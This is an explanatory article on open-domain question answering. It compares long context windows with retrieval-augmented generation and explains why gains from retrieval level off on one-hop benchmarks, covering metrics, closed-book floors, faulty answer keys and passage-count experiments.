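# Long context windows versus retrieval in question answering, and why retrieval gains level off on one-hop questions

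## One-hop and multi-hop questions, retrieval and context windows

Open-domain question answering is the task of answering factual questions from a large collection of text, such as Wikipedia, without being told where the answer lies. Most systems work in two stages. A retriever ranks passages by how well they match the question and selects the best few. A reader, now a large language model, then answers from the passages in its prompt. Researchers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Long-context prompting instead gives the model the whole document or collection. It became practical only when context windows grew. A context window is the most text a model can take in at once, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

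How much a system gains from retrieval depends a good deal on the kind of question. A one-hop question can be answered from a single passage. For example, *Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019) pairs the real Google query "what color was john wilkes booth's hair" with one paragraph of Booth's Wikipedia article, which gives the answer, jet-black. A multi-hop question needs facts from two or more passages, often because one fact determines what to look up next. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" To answer it from text, a system has to find that Giles died in Belfast, that Belfast is in Northern Ireland, and that Northern Ireland uses pounds sterling.

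### Two questions on their way through a system

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Gao, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) describes a standard routine in which the system cuts the collection into short pieces and indexes them before anyone asks a question. In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) cut the English Wikipedia of December 2018 into 21,015,324 non-overlapping passages of 100 words each and put the article's title at the front of every passage. They also tried natural paragraphs, but fixed-length passages gave better retrieval and better answers.

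The older way to rank passages is by the words they share with the question, usually with a formula called BM25. BM25 adds to a passage's score for each question word the passage contains. Rare words add more than common ones, each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and matches count for less in long passages. This suits the question about Booth because "Wilkes" and "Booth" are rare words, "hair" is not very common, and the title supplies the full name even where the paragraph has only the surname.

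BM25 fails when the question and passage use different words for the same thing. Karpukhin and colleagues give the example "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?", which a passage calling Sauron a villain would answer. They instead ranked passages using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. One neural network turns the question into 768 numbers, another does the same for each passage, and a passage's score is the dot product of the two lists. The system can compute all the passage embeddings in advance, so at question time it only has to encode the question and find the passages with the highest scores.

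Training moves each question's embedding closer to that of its gold passage, which is labelled as containing evidence needed for the answer, and further from those of other passages. A distractor is any passage in the prompt that does not help answer the question. A hard negative is a distractor that the retriever ranks highly because it resembles the question. Karpukhin and colleagues trained with one hard negative per question, taken from the top of BM25's ranking.

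The designer then chooses k, the number of passages or documents that go to the reader. Karpukhin and colleagues took k to be 20 to 100. For the Booth question, if the right passage is among the k, the reader only has to find "jet-black" in it and ignore the others.

The question about Billy Giles is harder. The passage on his life should rank near the top, because his name is rare. The passage on money in Northern Ireland shares perhaps one word with the question, "currency", and so do passages on the money of every other country. Embeddings do not solve this, since nothing in the question's wording points to Northern Ireland. The system can raise k to improve the chance of including the second passage, or it can use the mention of Belfast in the first passage to search again. If the reader model can already supply Belfast's location and currency, it needs only the passage on Giles. The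 number of hops is therefore an upper limit on how many passages a system must retrieve, and a model with more knowledge will often need fewer.

### The benchmarks

Natural Questions is a one-hop dataset because of how it was built. Kwiatkowski and colleagues started from queries of eight words or more that several people had typed into Google within a short time. An annotator saw each query with a Wikipedia page from the top five results and marked the paragraph, table or list that held everything needed for the answer. They instructed annotators to mark "no answer" if the information was spread across several paragraphs.

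Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) built *TriviaQA* by collecting about 95,000 questions with answers from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites, then searching for documents that contained the answers. This method doesn't guarantee that one passage is enough to answer a question. In a sample of 100 questions with Wikipedia evidence, 40% needed information from more than one sentence. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, still judged that a few neighbouring sentences in a single paragraph are enough to answer most TriviaQA questions, and later researchers have treated it as a one-hop benchmark. The label is reasonable for most of the questions, though a system that cuts text every 100 words can separate two sentences that are needed together.

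HotpotQA consists of 112,779 questions that crowd workers wrote while looking at two Wikipedia introductions. About three quarters of the questions were meant to use two articles joined by a hyperlink. For example, "when was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?" depends on identifying Thom Yorke, whom the question doesn't name. Yang and colleagues call this missing link a bridge entity. The other questions compare two named things, for instance whether Iron Maiden and AC/DC come from the same country.

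That difference appears when a system has to search. Yang and colleagues first gave their 2018 model ten paragraphs that always included the two gold ones, then made it find its own ten among the introductions of all Wikipedia articles. Exact match (the strict score defined below) fell from 43.4% to 19.8% on bridge questions and from 48.6% to 43.9% on comparison questions. They also estimated that about 6% of their questions need just one of the two paragraphs, so HotpotQA is not purely multi-hop either.

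2WikiMultiHopQA is larger and was built more mechanically. In *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) generated 192,606 questions by filling hand-written templates with facts from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. Some questions compare two things, some follow a chain, and some do both. A typical chain runs from the film *La La Land* to its distributor and then to the distributor's founder. For chain questions, the first paragraph had to mention the link (here, the distributor) but not the answer.

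Trivedi and colleagues built MuSiQue because they thought models could answer many existing multi-hop questions by a shortcut. They reasoned that a model that gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, answers a question of h hops with probability at most p to the power h, which is 0.66 for p = 0.9 and four hops. But if the model can guess the last step without the earlier ones, it succeeds with some probability r that does not shrink as hops are added. In a good multi-hop question, r is well below p to the power h.

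They therefore chained one-hop questions from five older datasets, including Natural Questions. They discarded a pair if a trained model could answer the second question with the first answer blanked out, or could answer either question without reading its text. About 25,000 questions of two to four hops remained. Of the 2,417 in the validation set, according to *ConRAG* (2026), 1,252 have two hops, 760 have three and 405 have four.

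Bamboogle has only 125 two-hop questions, so each one changes a system's score by 0.8 percentage points, and small differences between systems mean very little. According to *ParallelSearch* (2025), which uses it as a test set, its makers read random Wikipedia articles and joined two unrelated facts about the topic by hand. For example, they used the article on Voyager 2 to write "What rocket was the first spacecraft that ever approached Uranus launched on?" They kept a question only if a search engine's answer box got it wrong.

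### Scoring the search and scoring the answer

The basic measure of a retriever is recall at k, the share of questions for which a gold passage is among the top k. If the gold passages for four one-hop questions rank 1st, 3rd, 12th and 60th, recall is 50% at k = 5, 75% at k = 20 and 100% at k = 100. On Natural Questions, Karpukhin and colleagues measured recall of 59.1% at k = 20 and 73.7% at k = 100 for BM25, and 78.4% and 85.4% for their embeddings.

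Those figures are based on a looser rule than the definition, because any passage containing the answer counted, even if it lacked the facts needed to answer the question. Joshi and colleagues checked documents that contained the answer to a TriviaQA question and found that about 80% of those from Wikipedia, and 75% of those from the wider web, also had the necessary facts.

Retrieval for multi-hop questions should be measured by all-gold recall, the share of questions for which every needed passage is among the top k. If the three passages for the Billy Giles question ranked 1st, 15th and 400th, ordinary recall would count the question from k = 1, but all-gold recall would count it only from k = 400.

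Three scores are common for answers: exact match, F1 and containment accuracy. The first two come from *SQuAD* (2016), an early reading-comprehension dataset, and *BOS Summary* (2026) gives the same formulas. The scorer first normalises the text by putting it in lower case and removing punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". Exact match is 1 if the output then equals a listed answer and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Precision P is the share of the output's words that occur in the listed answer, recall R is the share of the listed answer's words that occur in the output, and F1 = 2PR / (P + R). If a question has several listed answers, the best score counts. Containment accuracy is 1 if a listed answer appears anywhere in the output. *Inference Scaling for Long-Context Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Yue, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) calls this score accuracy.

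Here are four possible outputs for the Billy Giles question, where the listed answer is "pound sterling":

| Output | Exact match | F1 | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pound sterling | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Pound | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| They use the pound sterling in Belfast | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| The euro, not the pound sterling | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |

The third output has six words after normalisation, two of them shared with the reference answer, so P = 1/3, R = 1 and F1 = 0.5. Most people would accept the first three outputs and reject the last. Containment also accepts three, but not the same three, and exact match accepts one. Even people do badly on exact match. On SQuAD's test questions, one person's answer exactly matched at least one of the others' only 77.0% of the time, and most mismatches occurred because somebody had added or dropped an unimportant word.

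Scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same measure. Yue and colleagues' best HotpotQA results for plain retrieval, with at most 128,000 tokens of input, were 45.7% by exact match, 50.9% by containment and 59.6 by F1. Any mistakes in the list of accepted answers also affect all three measures.

### Longer windows and three claims about retrieval

Gao and colleagues explain that text is split into chunks because context windows are limited. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had a window of 2,048 tokens, enough for roughly fifteen passages of 100 words. In 2021, Trivedi and colleagues discarded any source question whose paragraph ran over 300 words, to keep the contexts from being too long for the long-input models of the day. By the middle of 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o accepted 128,000 tokens, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus 200,000 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro two million.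 A million tokens is enough for more than 7,000 passages of 100 words.

Lee, Chen and colleagues (2024) argued in *Can Long-Context Language Models Subsume Retrieval, RAG, SQL, and More?* that a model with the whole collection in its prompt could replace the retriever. This would remove a weakness of retrieval, which is that the model answering the question cannot recover a passage the retriever missed. In their tests with 128,000 tokens of text, Gemini 1.5 Pro found the right passages about as well as a dedicated retriever.

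"Retrieval is unnecessary" can mean at least three things, though, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

A model may need no outside text because it can already answer the questions from memory, whatever the size of its context window. This can be tested by comparing its closed-book accuracy, when it answers with no passages, with its accuracy when given passages. It was plainly not true of Gemini 1.5 Flash on HotpotQA in 2024, when Yue and colleagues measured 25.2% from memory (by containment) and up to 50.9% with retrieved documents. A newer model will answer more questions from memory, but no model can do so for events after its training or documents it never saw.

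The claim that retrieval is unnecessary can also mean that the whole collection fits into the window, so no passages have to be selected. On this reading, the model still needs the text. Lee and colleagues tested this by giving one system the whole collection and another only the passages a retriever picked from it, for the same questions. Their result holds only for collections of the size and kind they tested, which consisted of gold passages padded with randomly chosen ones. Random passages are easier to ignore than hard negatives. Wikipedia, as Karpukhin and colleagues split it, has about 2.1 billion words, so a window of two million tokens holds less than a thousandth of it, and such a prompt would also be costly.

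Yue and colleagues concluded that giving the reader more documents does not reliably help unless something ranks or filters them well. They raised k, the number of retrieved documents, from 0 to 1,000 with the same retriever and reader, and measured both recall and accuracy. On the multi-hop benchmarks, recall was nearly perfect at the top of that range, but accuracy peaked somewhere between 100 and 500 documents. This is evidence against the most modest argument for long context windows, which keeps the retriever but holds that it no longer has to be good because the gold passage will be somewhere among 1,000 documents.

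They also tried systems that call the model several times for one question. To compare these fairly, they measured each method's effective context length, the total input tokens it uses across all calls for a question. Five calls of 100,000 tokens count as 500,000, even if no single prompt comes near the window's limit.

In the same study, accuracy on Natural Questions and TriviaQA stopped rising after a few dozen documents. Such a plateau, a range of k over which more passages no longer measurably raise accuracy, does not by itself show whether ranking matters. The retriever may have already put the gold passage near the top, so that later documents added nothing, or new distractors may have hurt the reader as much as new evidence helped it. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to know whether the gold passage was in the prompt for each question the reader got wrong.

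## How much room retrieval has: known answers and faulty answer keys

Accuracy can also level off because the benchmark leaves little room for improvement, regardless of the retriever or the passages. Before adding any passages, it helps to measure the floor and the ceiling. The floor is closed-book accuracy, the model's score from memory. The ceiling is the best score any system could get on that benchmark, and it is usually below 100% because some of the listed answers are wrong, incomplete or out of date. Retrieval can add at most the ceiling minus the floor.

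The measured gain will often be smaller still, because passages also mislead the model on some questions it would otherwise get right. Suppose accuracy is 70% without retrieval and can reach at most 90%. If passages correct the answers to half of the 20% of questions that could improve, but turn right answers into wrong ones on 3% of all questions, accuracy rises to 77%. That seven-point gain may look like poor retrieval, even though the passages fixed half of the answers they could have fixed.

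### Why models know so many of the answers

One-hop benchmarks mostly ask about popular subjects, which the web pages that models learn from cover many times over. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, measured this coverage for nanochat, a family of small models whose training text is public. They searched its 97 million web documents for answers to 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, and used a language model to discard documents that contained the right words by coincidence. At least one document answered the question in 66.2% of cases. In the larger nanochat models, which have about two billion parameters, closed-book accuracy was more than twice as high for answers found in more than 50 documents as for answers found in one to five. One of those models got only 0.8% right when the search had found no supporting document. The leading models learn from far more text, so they have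 probably seen a larger share of the answers.

Some test questions also closely resemble questions in the benchmark's training set. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, checked 1,000 test questions each from Natural Questions and TriviaQA by hand. They found a training question with the same meaning and answer for 32.5% of the Natural Questions sample and 33.6% of the TriviaQA sample. For example, the Natural Questions test set contains "who plays max voice in a goofy movie", and the training set contains "who does max voice in a goofy movie".

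T5, a Google model that had trained on the benchmark's questions and answered from memory, got 77.2% of the repeated Natural Questions items right by exact match, but only 9.4% of the items whose answers never appeared in the training set. A system that read 100 retrieved passages scored 71.3% and 34.5% on the same two groups. The comparison is rough because the second system used a smaller T5 model to read the passages, but retrieval seems to have added about 25 points on the questions with unseen answers and nothing on the repeated ones.

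Most systems now give a language model instructions and perhaps a few examples, without training it on the benchmark. The model may still have memorised answers, because both benchmarks have been on the web for years and may be in its training data. Researchers call this contamination, and it is hard for outsiders to prove. On its *SimpleQA Verified* page, for example, Epoch AI says it suspects Qwen3-Max-Instruct of contamination on a newer test.

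### Closed-book scores of newer models

By 2023, a model answering from memory could already score high on two one-hop benchmarks, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. For *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023), people graded the answers of five systems. The two best were ChatGPT-4, which answered from memory, and BingChat, which could search the web. Both got roughly 80% on Natural Questions and 86% on TriviaQA, so web search gave BingChat no visible advantage. In *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), Haas, Yona and colleagues call both benchmarks saturated, meaning that they no longer separate the leading models.

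OpenAI released SimpleQA in 2024 as a harder replacement, with 4,326 short questions that are mostly about obscure facts. Haas and colleagues cut it to 1,000 and, when choosing between similar questions, preferred those that three leading models had all got wrong. A typical question is "From which university did David Hibbett receive his Bachelor of Arts degree?" More than nine in ten of the 1,000 questions need only one step. Without tools, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 55.3% correctly and GPT-5 50.9%, but scores were nearly perfect when models could use tools such as web search. One-hop questions can therefore leave more than 40 points for retrieval to gain if the model cannot recall the answers. Ordinary users' questions will leave less, because this set favors questions that models got wrong.

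*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), from Google, includes a closed-book test limited to questions that models found hard and whose answers appear in Wikipedia. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* lists scores of 76.4% for Gemini 3 Pro, 55.8% for GPT-5 and 30.6% for Claude Opus 4.5.

Part of such a difference can come from models declining to answer. In the tests by Haas and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 attempted 35.5% of the questions and got 54.1% of those right, so its overall accuracy was 19.2%. Epoch AI found that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the same 1,000 questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. Since August 2026, Epoch AI has instructed models not to abstain. Refusals lower the accuracy measured without retrieval, which makes retrieval look more useful than it is, because the model would have got some of the declined questions right.

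The floor also depends on whether the model reasons before it answers. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the text that leads up to it in the original article, and as known only if the model could also answer four differently worded questions about it, two of them in the reverse direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% of them without reasoning and 11% to 12% with reasoning. An experimenter who allows reasoning only when the model has passages will therefore credit retrieval with some of the gain from reasoning.

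Popularity affected recall much more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-visited fifth. Without reasoning, it recalled 84.6% of the stored popular facts and 63.3% of the stored rare ones. Reasoning narrowed the difference, adding 11.3 points for popular facts and 20.1 for rare ones.

The PopQA benchmark tests this dependence with questions about subjects that range from famous to obscure. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) had models judge whether other models' answers were correct. A Qwen model with eight billion parameters judged 44% of PopQA answers correctly from memory, which is worse than tossing a coin, and 88% with three retrieved passages. On TriviaQA it improved only from 71% to 84%. These are not closed-book scores in the usual sense, but they fit the pattern that passages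 add most when the subject is obscure.

### Removing the questions a model already knows

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Long Context vs. RAG for LLMs*, tried to get rid of the floor. They gave GPT-4o 19,188 questions from 12 datasets with no accompanying text, and dropped every question that it answered correctly by exact match. That left 13,628 questions, or 71%. The share varied a great deal between datasets:

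| Dataset | Share left after filtering | Questions left |
|---|---|---|
| QASPER (questions about research papers) | 98% | 2,674 of 2,718 |
| MuSiQue | 76% | 1,663 of 2,200 |
| HotpotQA | 51% | 1,113 of 2,200 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 45% | 1,036 of 2,300 |
| Natural Questions | 34% | 373 of 1,109 |

Filtering makes differences between methods look larger. On the 373 remaining questions from Natural Questions, Li and colleagues found that the model answered 189 correctly with the whole text and 138 with retrieved text, a difference of 14 percentage points. If both methods had also got the 736 dropped questions right, they would have scored 83% and 79% on the full set. The smaller difference is closer to what a user with such questions would notice, while the larger one is more useful for comparing how well the methods handle text.

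The filter keeps questions that GPT-4o knew but answered in different words from the listed answer, so some of the remaining questions don't need any text. It also concentrates faulty answer keys, because a model that gives the right answer to a question with a wrong key will seem not to know it. If 5% of the 1,109 keys were wrong, nearly all of those 55 or so questions would survive the filter and make up about 15% of the remaining 373. Filtering therefore lowers the highest score a system can reach by answering correctly, as well as the score a model gets without any text. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected version of a long-document benchmark, used the same effect to find errors by checking questions that one system had answered confidently but scored zero on.

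### Why a correct answer can score zero

Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) made the best-known attempt to measure how far exact match understates accuracy, in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*. They collected answers from 12 systems to 301 questions from Natural Questions. Ten of the systems retrieved passages from Wikipedia. The other two used InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, to answer from memory, one with example questions in the prompt and one without. Two of the researchers graded all 1,490 distinct answers without knowing which system had produced them or which were in the answer key. They could use a search engine, and a third person settled the 202 cases where they disagreed.

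Accuracy rose by 24 points on average, and by 18 points for the ten retrieval systems. InstructGPT without examples rose from 12.6% to 71.4%, mostly because its long-sentence answers had failed exact match. With examples, it rose from 33.9%, behind all ten retrieval systems, to 75.8%, ahead of all of them.

The graders accepted 493 answers that exact match had rejected. Half of these were the listed answer in different words, such as "B. R. Ambedkar" for "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar". About a fifth were for questions with many possible answers, of which the key listed only some. Another 15% were either more or less specific than the listed answer, as with "1960" and "July 4, 1960" for when the fiftieth star was added to the US flag.

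Faults in the data accounted for 14%. Some answer keys were wrong. For example, the listed answer to "what is the largest ethnic group in Mexico today?" was K'iche', a Maya people, when it should have been Mestizos. A model that answers "K'iche'" from memory probably learned it from the benchmark.

Other questions were ambiguous. AmbigQA, a 2020 dataset that gives an answer for each reading of such questions, showed that they are common in Natural Questions. Often the missing detail is the date of asking. "When does the next episode of iZombie air?" had at least two right answers in 2018 alone. For a question listed by Gu and colleagues about who won "last year's" NCAA women's basketball, the answer key gives South Carolina. A system that searches up-to-date documents will find a later champion and score zero, so fresher documents can lower the score on an old benchmark.

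String matching understates accuracy more when the answer key lists fewer answers. Lewis and colleagues counted 13.7 listed answers per question in TriviaQA and 1.2 in Natural Questions. In *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, accuracy on Natural Questions was 13 points higher under human grading than under string matching, averaged over the five systems, but only 2 points higher on TriviaQA. Kamalloo and colleagues also regraded answers to 444 questions from a 2002 contest, whose keys are patterns that allow for variant wordings, and accuracy rose by an average of 9.9 points.

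Newer benchmarks have faulty keys too. When Haas and colleagues cleaned SimpleQA, they removed 145 of the 1,218 questions left at that stage because sources conflicted or the question was ambiguous. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites a review that found between 2% and 42% of questions invalid, depending on the benchmark.

Many researchers now use a language model as the grader, which is much cheaper than using people. In the study by Kamalloo and colleagues, InstructGPT as grader recovered about 70% of the correct answers that exact match had rejected. But it also accepted 30 long answers that people had marked wrong, a tenth of the 301 questions. InstructGPT had written these answers when prompted without examples. GPT-4 as grader accepted only 9 of them. A lenient grader can wrongly raise the score without retrieval, since models answering from memory tend to invent plausible details.

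### A worked example

The same 301 questions give an estimate of how much room retrieval has on Natural Questions. About 73% of the retrieval systems' answers that the graders accepted also counted as correct under exact match. A system that got every question right, and worded its answers like those systems, would therefore reach a ceiling of about 73% by exact match. With hand grading, the ceiling is somewhat below 100% because people cannot agree on the answers to some questions.

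| Scoring | Floor (InstructGPT from memory, with examples) | Best retrieval system | Ceiling | Room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 33.9% | 53.2% | about 73% | about 39 points |
| By hand | 75.8% | 73.1% | at most 100% | at most 24 points |

Retrieval appears to add 19 points when answers are scored by exact match, but to lose almost 3 when they are graded by hand. The loss amounts to only eight questions and could be chance. Neither figure isolates the effect of retrieval, because the retrieval systems had much smaller readers than InstructGPT. A proper test would give the same model the questions with and without passages. The most that retrieval could add is easier to estimate, since it depends only on the model's score from memory and the highest possible score. In 2023, ChatGPT-4 got roughly 80% right from memory on Natural Questions, which leaves at most 20 points to gain. It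 got 86% on TriviaQA, which leaves at most 14.

MuSiQue leaves much more room for retrieval. When Yue and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on it in 2024, the model got 6.6% of the questions right by containment with no documents. Even if MuSiQue's answer key were as incomplete as that of Natural Questions, there would be about 66 points to gain. Their best method, which searched several times per question, reached 30.5%, a gain of about 24 points. Gemini 1.5 Flash was a small model and would also have scored lower than ChatGPT-4 on one-hop questions without documents, but that can't account for most of a difference this large.

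Some multi-hop benchmarks leave less room for retrieval to help. Answering from memory, the same model got 19.2% on Bamboogle and 30.7% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Comparison questions probably raise the 2WikiMultiHopQA score, since a model can often guess the answers.

### Recognising a plateau caused by the benchmark

If the benchmark stops accuracy from rising, the plateau should be close to the highest score the benchmark allows. The most direct test is to grade by hand a random sample of the answers that scored zero with the largest number of retrieved passages. If most are acceptable, the answer key is holding the score down, and more passages cannot help. If most are wrong, the cause is retrieval or reading.

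The sample has to be random to give an error rate for the whole benchmark. *ListQA* (2026), a test of answers in list form, checked 481 of its questions against the source tables and found errors in 8, or 1.7% (95% confidence interval 0.8% to 3.2%). Searching only among suspicious answers finds more errors for the same effort, but *MMLongBench-Doc-V2*, which used this method, notes that its overall error rate is therefore unmeasured.

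It also helps to draw separate accuracy curves for the questions the model got right from memory and those it got wrong. Compared with using no passages, retrieval can only lower the first curve and raise the second. If the second is still rising while the total is flat, new passages are correcting some answers and causing an equal number of errors on questions the model already got right, which a single curve would hide.

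The one-hop plateau that Yue and colleagues found does not look like a ceiling effect alone. Gemini 1.5 Flash peaked at 54.6% on Natural Questions and 69.0% on TriviaQA, scored by containment. Its Natural Questions peak is about 18 points below the exact-match ceiling worked out above, even though containment is usually the more lenient score. The true gap may be smaller, since the questions a model still gets wrong probably include more than their share of faulty keys. The evidence is clearer on TriviaQA, where string matching misses few correct answers because the lists of accepted answers are long. The best system in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* had already scored 82.1% there by string matching in 2023, 13 points above Gemini 1.5 Flash's peak.

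## Adding passages to one-hop questions: what the experiments found

After establishing the floor and the ceiling, experimenters raise k, the number of retrieved passages, and measure how accuracy changes between the two. On one-hop questions, accuracy usually climbs steeply over the first few passages, then levels off, and sometimes falls. Most of the debate is about the flat part, where accuracy changes by only a point or two from one k to the next. Chance can produce differences of that size on most benchmarks, so experimenters need to measure carefully before trying to explain the curve's shape.

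### Drawing the curve

The gaps between values of k should widen as k grows, because adding a second passage usually changes accuracy more than adding a 101st. Yue and colleagues used 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100, 200, 500 and 1,000. Including zero gives closed-book accuracy under the same conditions as the other values.

Experiments also have to keep adding passages well past the first flat stretch, because accuracy can rise again. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) reports a test of different passage counts on 51 questions about one document. Going from four passages to eight changed accuracy by at most two percentage points, or one question, but going from eight to 16 raised it from 17.6% to 35.3%.

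An experiment that varies the number of retrieved passages, k, should keep everything else fixed, including the model, retriever, prompt wording, scoring rule and chunking method. If chunk size changes along with k, the curve mixes the two effects. In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a filter discarded short leftover chunks before retrieval, which removed the answers to 23 of 500 questions at a chunk size of 80 but only three at 140.

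The order of the passages also affects scores. *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models* (2025) compared systems that read up to 30,000 tokens of retrieved text. A system that put the retrieved passages back into their original document order scored 93.1%, compared with 87.8% for plain retrieval. That five-point gain is larger than several of the effects of k described below.

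Finally, the experimenter should ask the same questions at every k. Suppose a system answers 55% of 1,200 questions correctly. The standard error is the typical distance between the score on a random sample of questions and the score on all questions of that kind. In this case it is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 1,200), or about 1.4 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 52% to 58%. If the experimenter tests another k on 1,200 new questions, the standard error of the difference is about 2 points, so a gap of less than 4 points could easily be chance.

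Testing both values of k on the same questions narrows the interval, because most questions get the same verdict at both values and drop out of the comparison. Suppose 60 wrong answers become right between 20 and 50 documents, while 48 right answers become wrong. Accuracy rises by 12 questions out of 1,200, or one point. The standard error of this paired difference is about √108 / 1,200, or 0.9 points, and the 95% interval runs from −0.7 to +2.7, so the gain could still be zero. If answers changed at the same rate, a test would need about 3,500 questions for the interval around a one-point gain to exclude zero.

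Many researchers compute such intervals by bootstrapping. *Re:CAP* (2026) does this to compare the recall of two retrieval systems at a range of depths. It takes the difference in recall between the systems on each question, draws 1,000 random samples of the questions, with repeats allowed, and averages the differences in each sample. The interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of those averages. The same method can compare answers at two values of k.

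### The 2024 Google DeepMind experiment

The best-known test of adding passages on one-hop questions is a side experiment in a 2024 Google DeepMind study by Yue and colleagues. Gemini 1.5 Flash, which had a one-million-token window, answered the questions using Wikipedia documents retrieved by Gecko, an embedding model with about a billion parameters. The researchers kept only the first 1,024 words of longer documents. They listed the documents from worst match to best, which put the best match next to the question.

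The researchers varied both k, from 0 to 1,000 documents, and the number of worked examples in the prompt, which was 0 or a power of two up to 256. Each example contained another question, its answer and the k documents retrieved for it. The researchers call this method demonstration-based RAG, or DRAG. They hoped the model would learn from the examples how to find the relevant document among the others.

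This design makes prompts much longer than they would be with k documents alone. With 20 documents per question and one example, the prompt contains 40 documents, half of them retrieved for the example question. With 50 documents and four examples, it contains 250. Many of the larger combinations cannot fit in the context window; 1,000 documents with 256 examples, for instance, would come to 257,000.

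On TriviaQA, accuracy by containment generally rose with more documents. It was highest, at 69.0%, with 50 documents. On Natural Questions, it rose up to about 10 or 20 documents, then improved little or fell slightly. The highest score on Natural Questions was 54.6%, with 20 documents and one example. On both benchmarks, the best number of examples was between one and four.

Neither peak locates the optimum precisely. Yue and colleagues sampled 1,200 questions from each of their larger multi-hop datasets but don't give a sample size for the one-hop datasets. If they used 1,200 there too, the 54.6% has the standard error of 1.4 points worked out above, and the slight fall beyond 20 documents may be noise. The highest score in a large grid is also likely to be inflated by luck. If ten settings were equally good, and answers changed between them as often as in the example above, the best of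 the ten would score about one point above their average by chance.

The researchers briefly suggest that the trend may come partly from the nature of one-hop questions and partly from how relevant the retrieved documents are, but they did not test either cause. Presumably they mean that one passage is enough to answer a one-hop question, and that low-ranked documents match the question poorly. The shape of the curve cannot show which cause matters more.

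Their measurements of the retriever don't settle this either. Recall kept rising with more documents, but mean reciprocal rank levelled off at about 100 documents. This measure gives each question a score of 1/r, where r is the rank of its first gold document. Yue and colleagues took the levelling-off as a sign that extra documents bring in noise, but the formula makes it almost inevitable. A gold document that first turns up at rank 200 adds only 0.005 to its question's score, however useful it is to the reader.

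The paper's comparison of the one-hop plateau with the multi-hop benchmarks involves different methods. The one-hop sets were tested only with DRAG, which searches once. The multi-hop sets were also tested with a method that breaks a question into simpler ones and searches for each, and most of the gains from very long inputs came from that method. With DRAG alone, accuracy on the multi-hop HotpotQA was also nearly flat, at 52.0% with up to 32,000 tokens and 52.2% with up to a million. Some of the apparent difference between one-hop and multi-hop questions therefore comes from the difference in methods.

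### Other models, same early bend

A year earlier, *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reported a simpler sweep on Natural Questions, with no worked examples. It used the 2,655 questions whose annotated evidence is a paragraph rather than a table or list, retrieved Wikipedia passages of at most 100 tokens, and scored answers by containment. Going from 20 documents to 50 added about 1.5 points for OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and about 1 point for Anthropic's Claude-1.3, although recall was still rising. With that many questions, and answers changing at the rate assumed earlier, the paired interval would extend about 1.1 points on either side, so the gain for GPT-3.5-Turbo is probably real but the gain for Claude-1.3 is doubtful.

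GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 56.1% of the questions correctly with no documents and 88.3% when it received only the document with the answer. Since that one document was enough for nearly nine questions in ten, adding more could help mainly when the retriever had ranked the document with the answer low.

Liu and colleagues concluded that the models were failing to use the extra documents. That may be right, but rising recall and flat accuracy don't prove it. GPT-3.5-Turbo could answer more than half the questions without any documents, so it was probably already getting some questions right before their gold document appeared between ranks 20 and 50.

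Leng, Havens and colleagues (2024), in *Long Context RAG Performance of Large Language Models*, ran the same kind of test on 20 models. They filled prompts of 2,000 to 128,000 tokens, and up to two million for Google's Gemini models, with retrieved chunks of 512 tokens. The questions came from three sets: 139 about the software of Databricks (the researchers' employer), 150 about company finances (FinanceBench) and 534 from Natural Questions. GPT-4o graded the answers. The table gives the average score of each of four models over the three sets, and the retriever's recall on two of the sets, in percent.

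| Prompt length (tokens) | 2,000 | 8,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | about 125,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chunks retrieved | 1 | 13 | 61 | 125 | 253 |
| o1-preview, score | 58.2 | 77.2 | 79.9 | 83.1 | 76.3 |
| GPT-4o, score | 46.7 | 72.1 | 75.9 | 76.9 | 76.7 |
| GPT-4, score | 46.6 | 64.0 | 62.2 | 58.5 | 45.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, score | 44.5 | 61.5 | 59.4 | 58.7 | 42.6 |
| Recall, Natural Questions | 84.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
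| Recall, FinanceBench | 9.7 | 49.3 | 76.4 | 85.6 | 91.6 |

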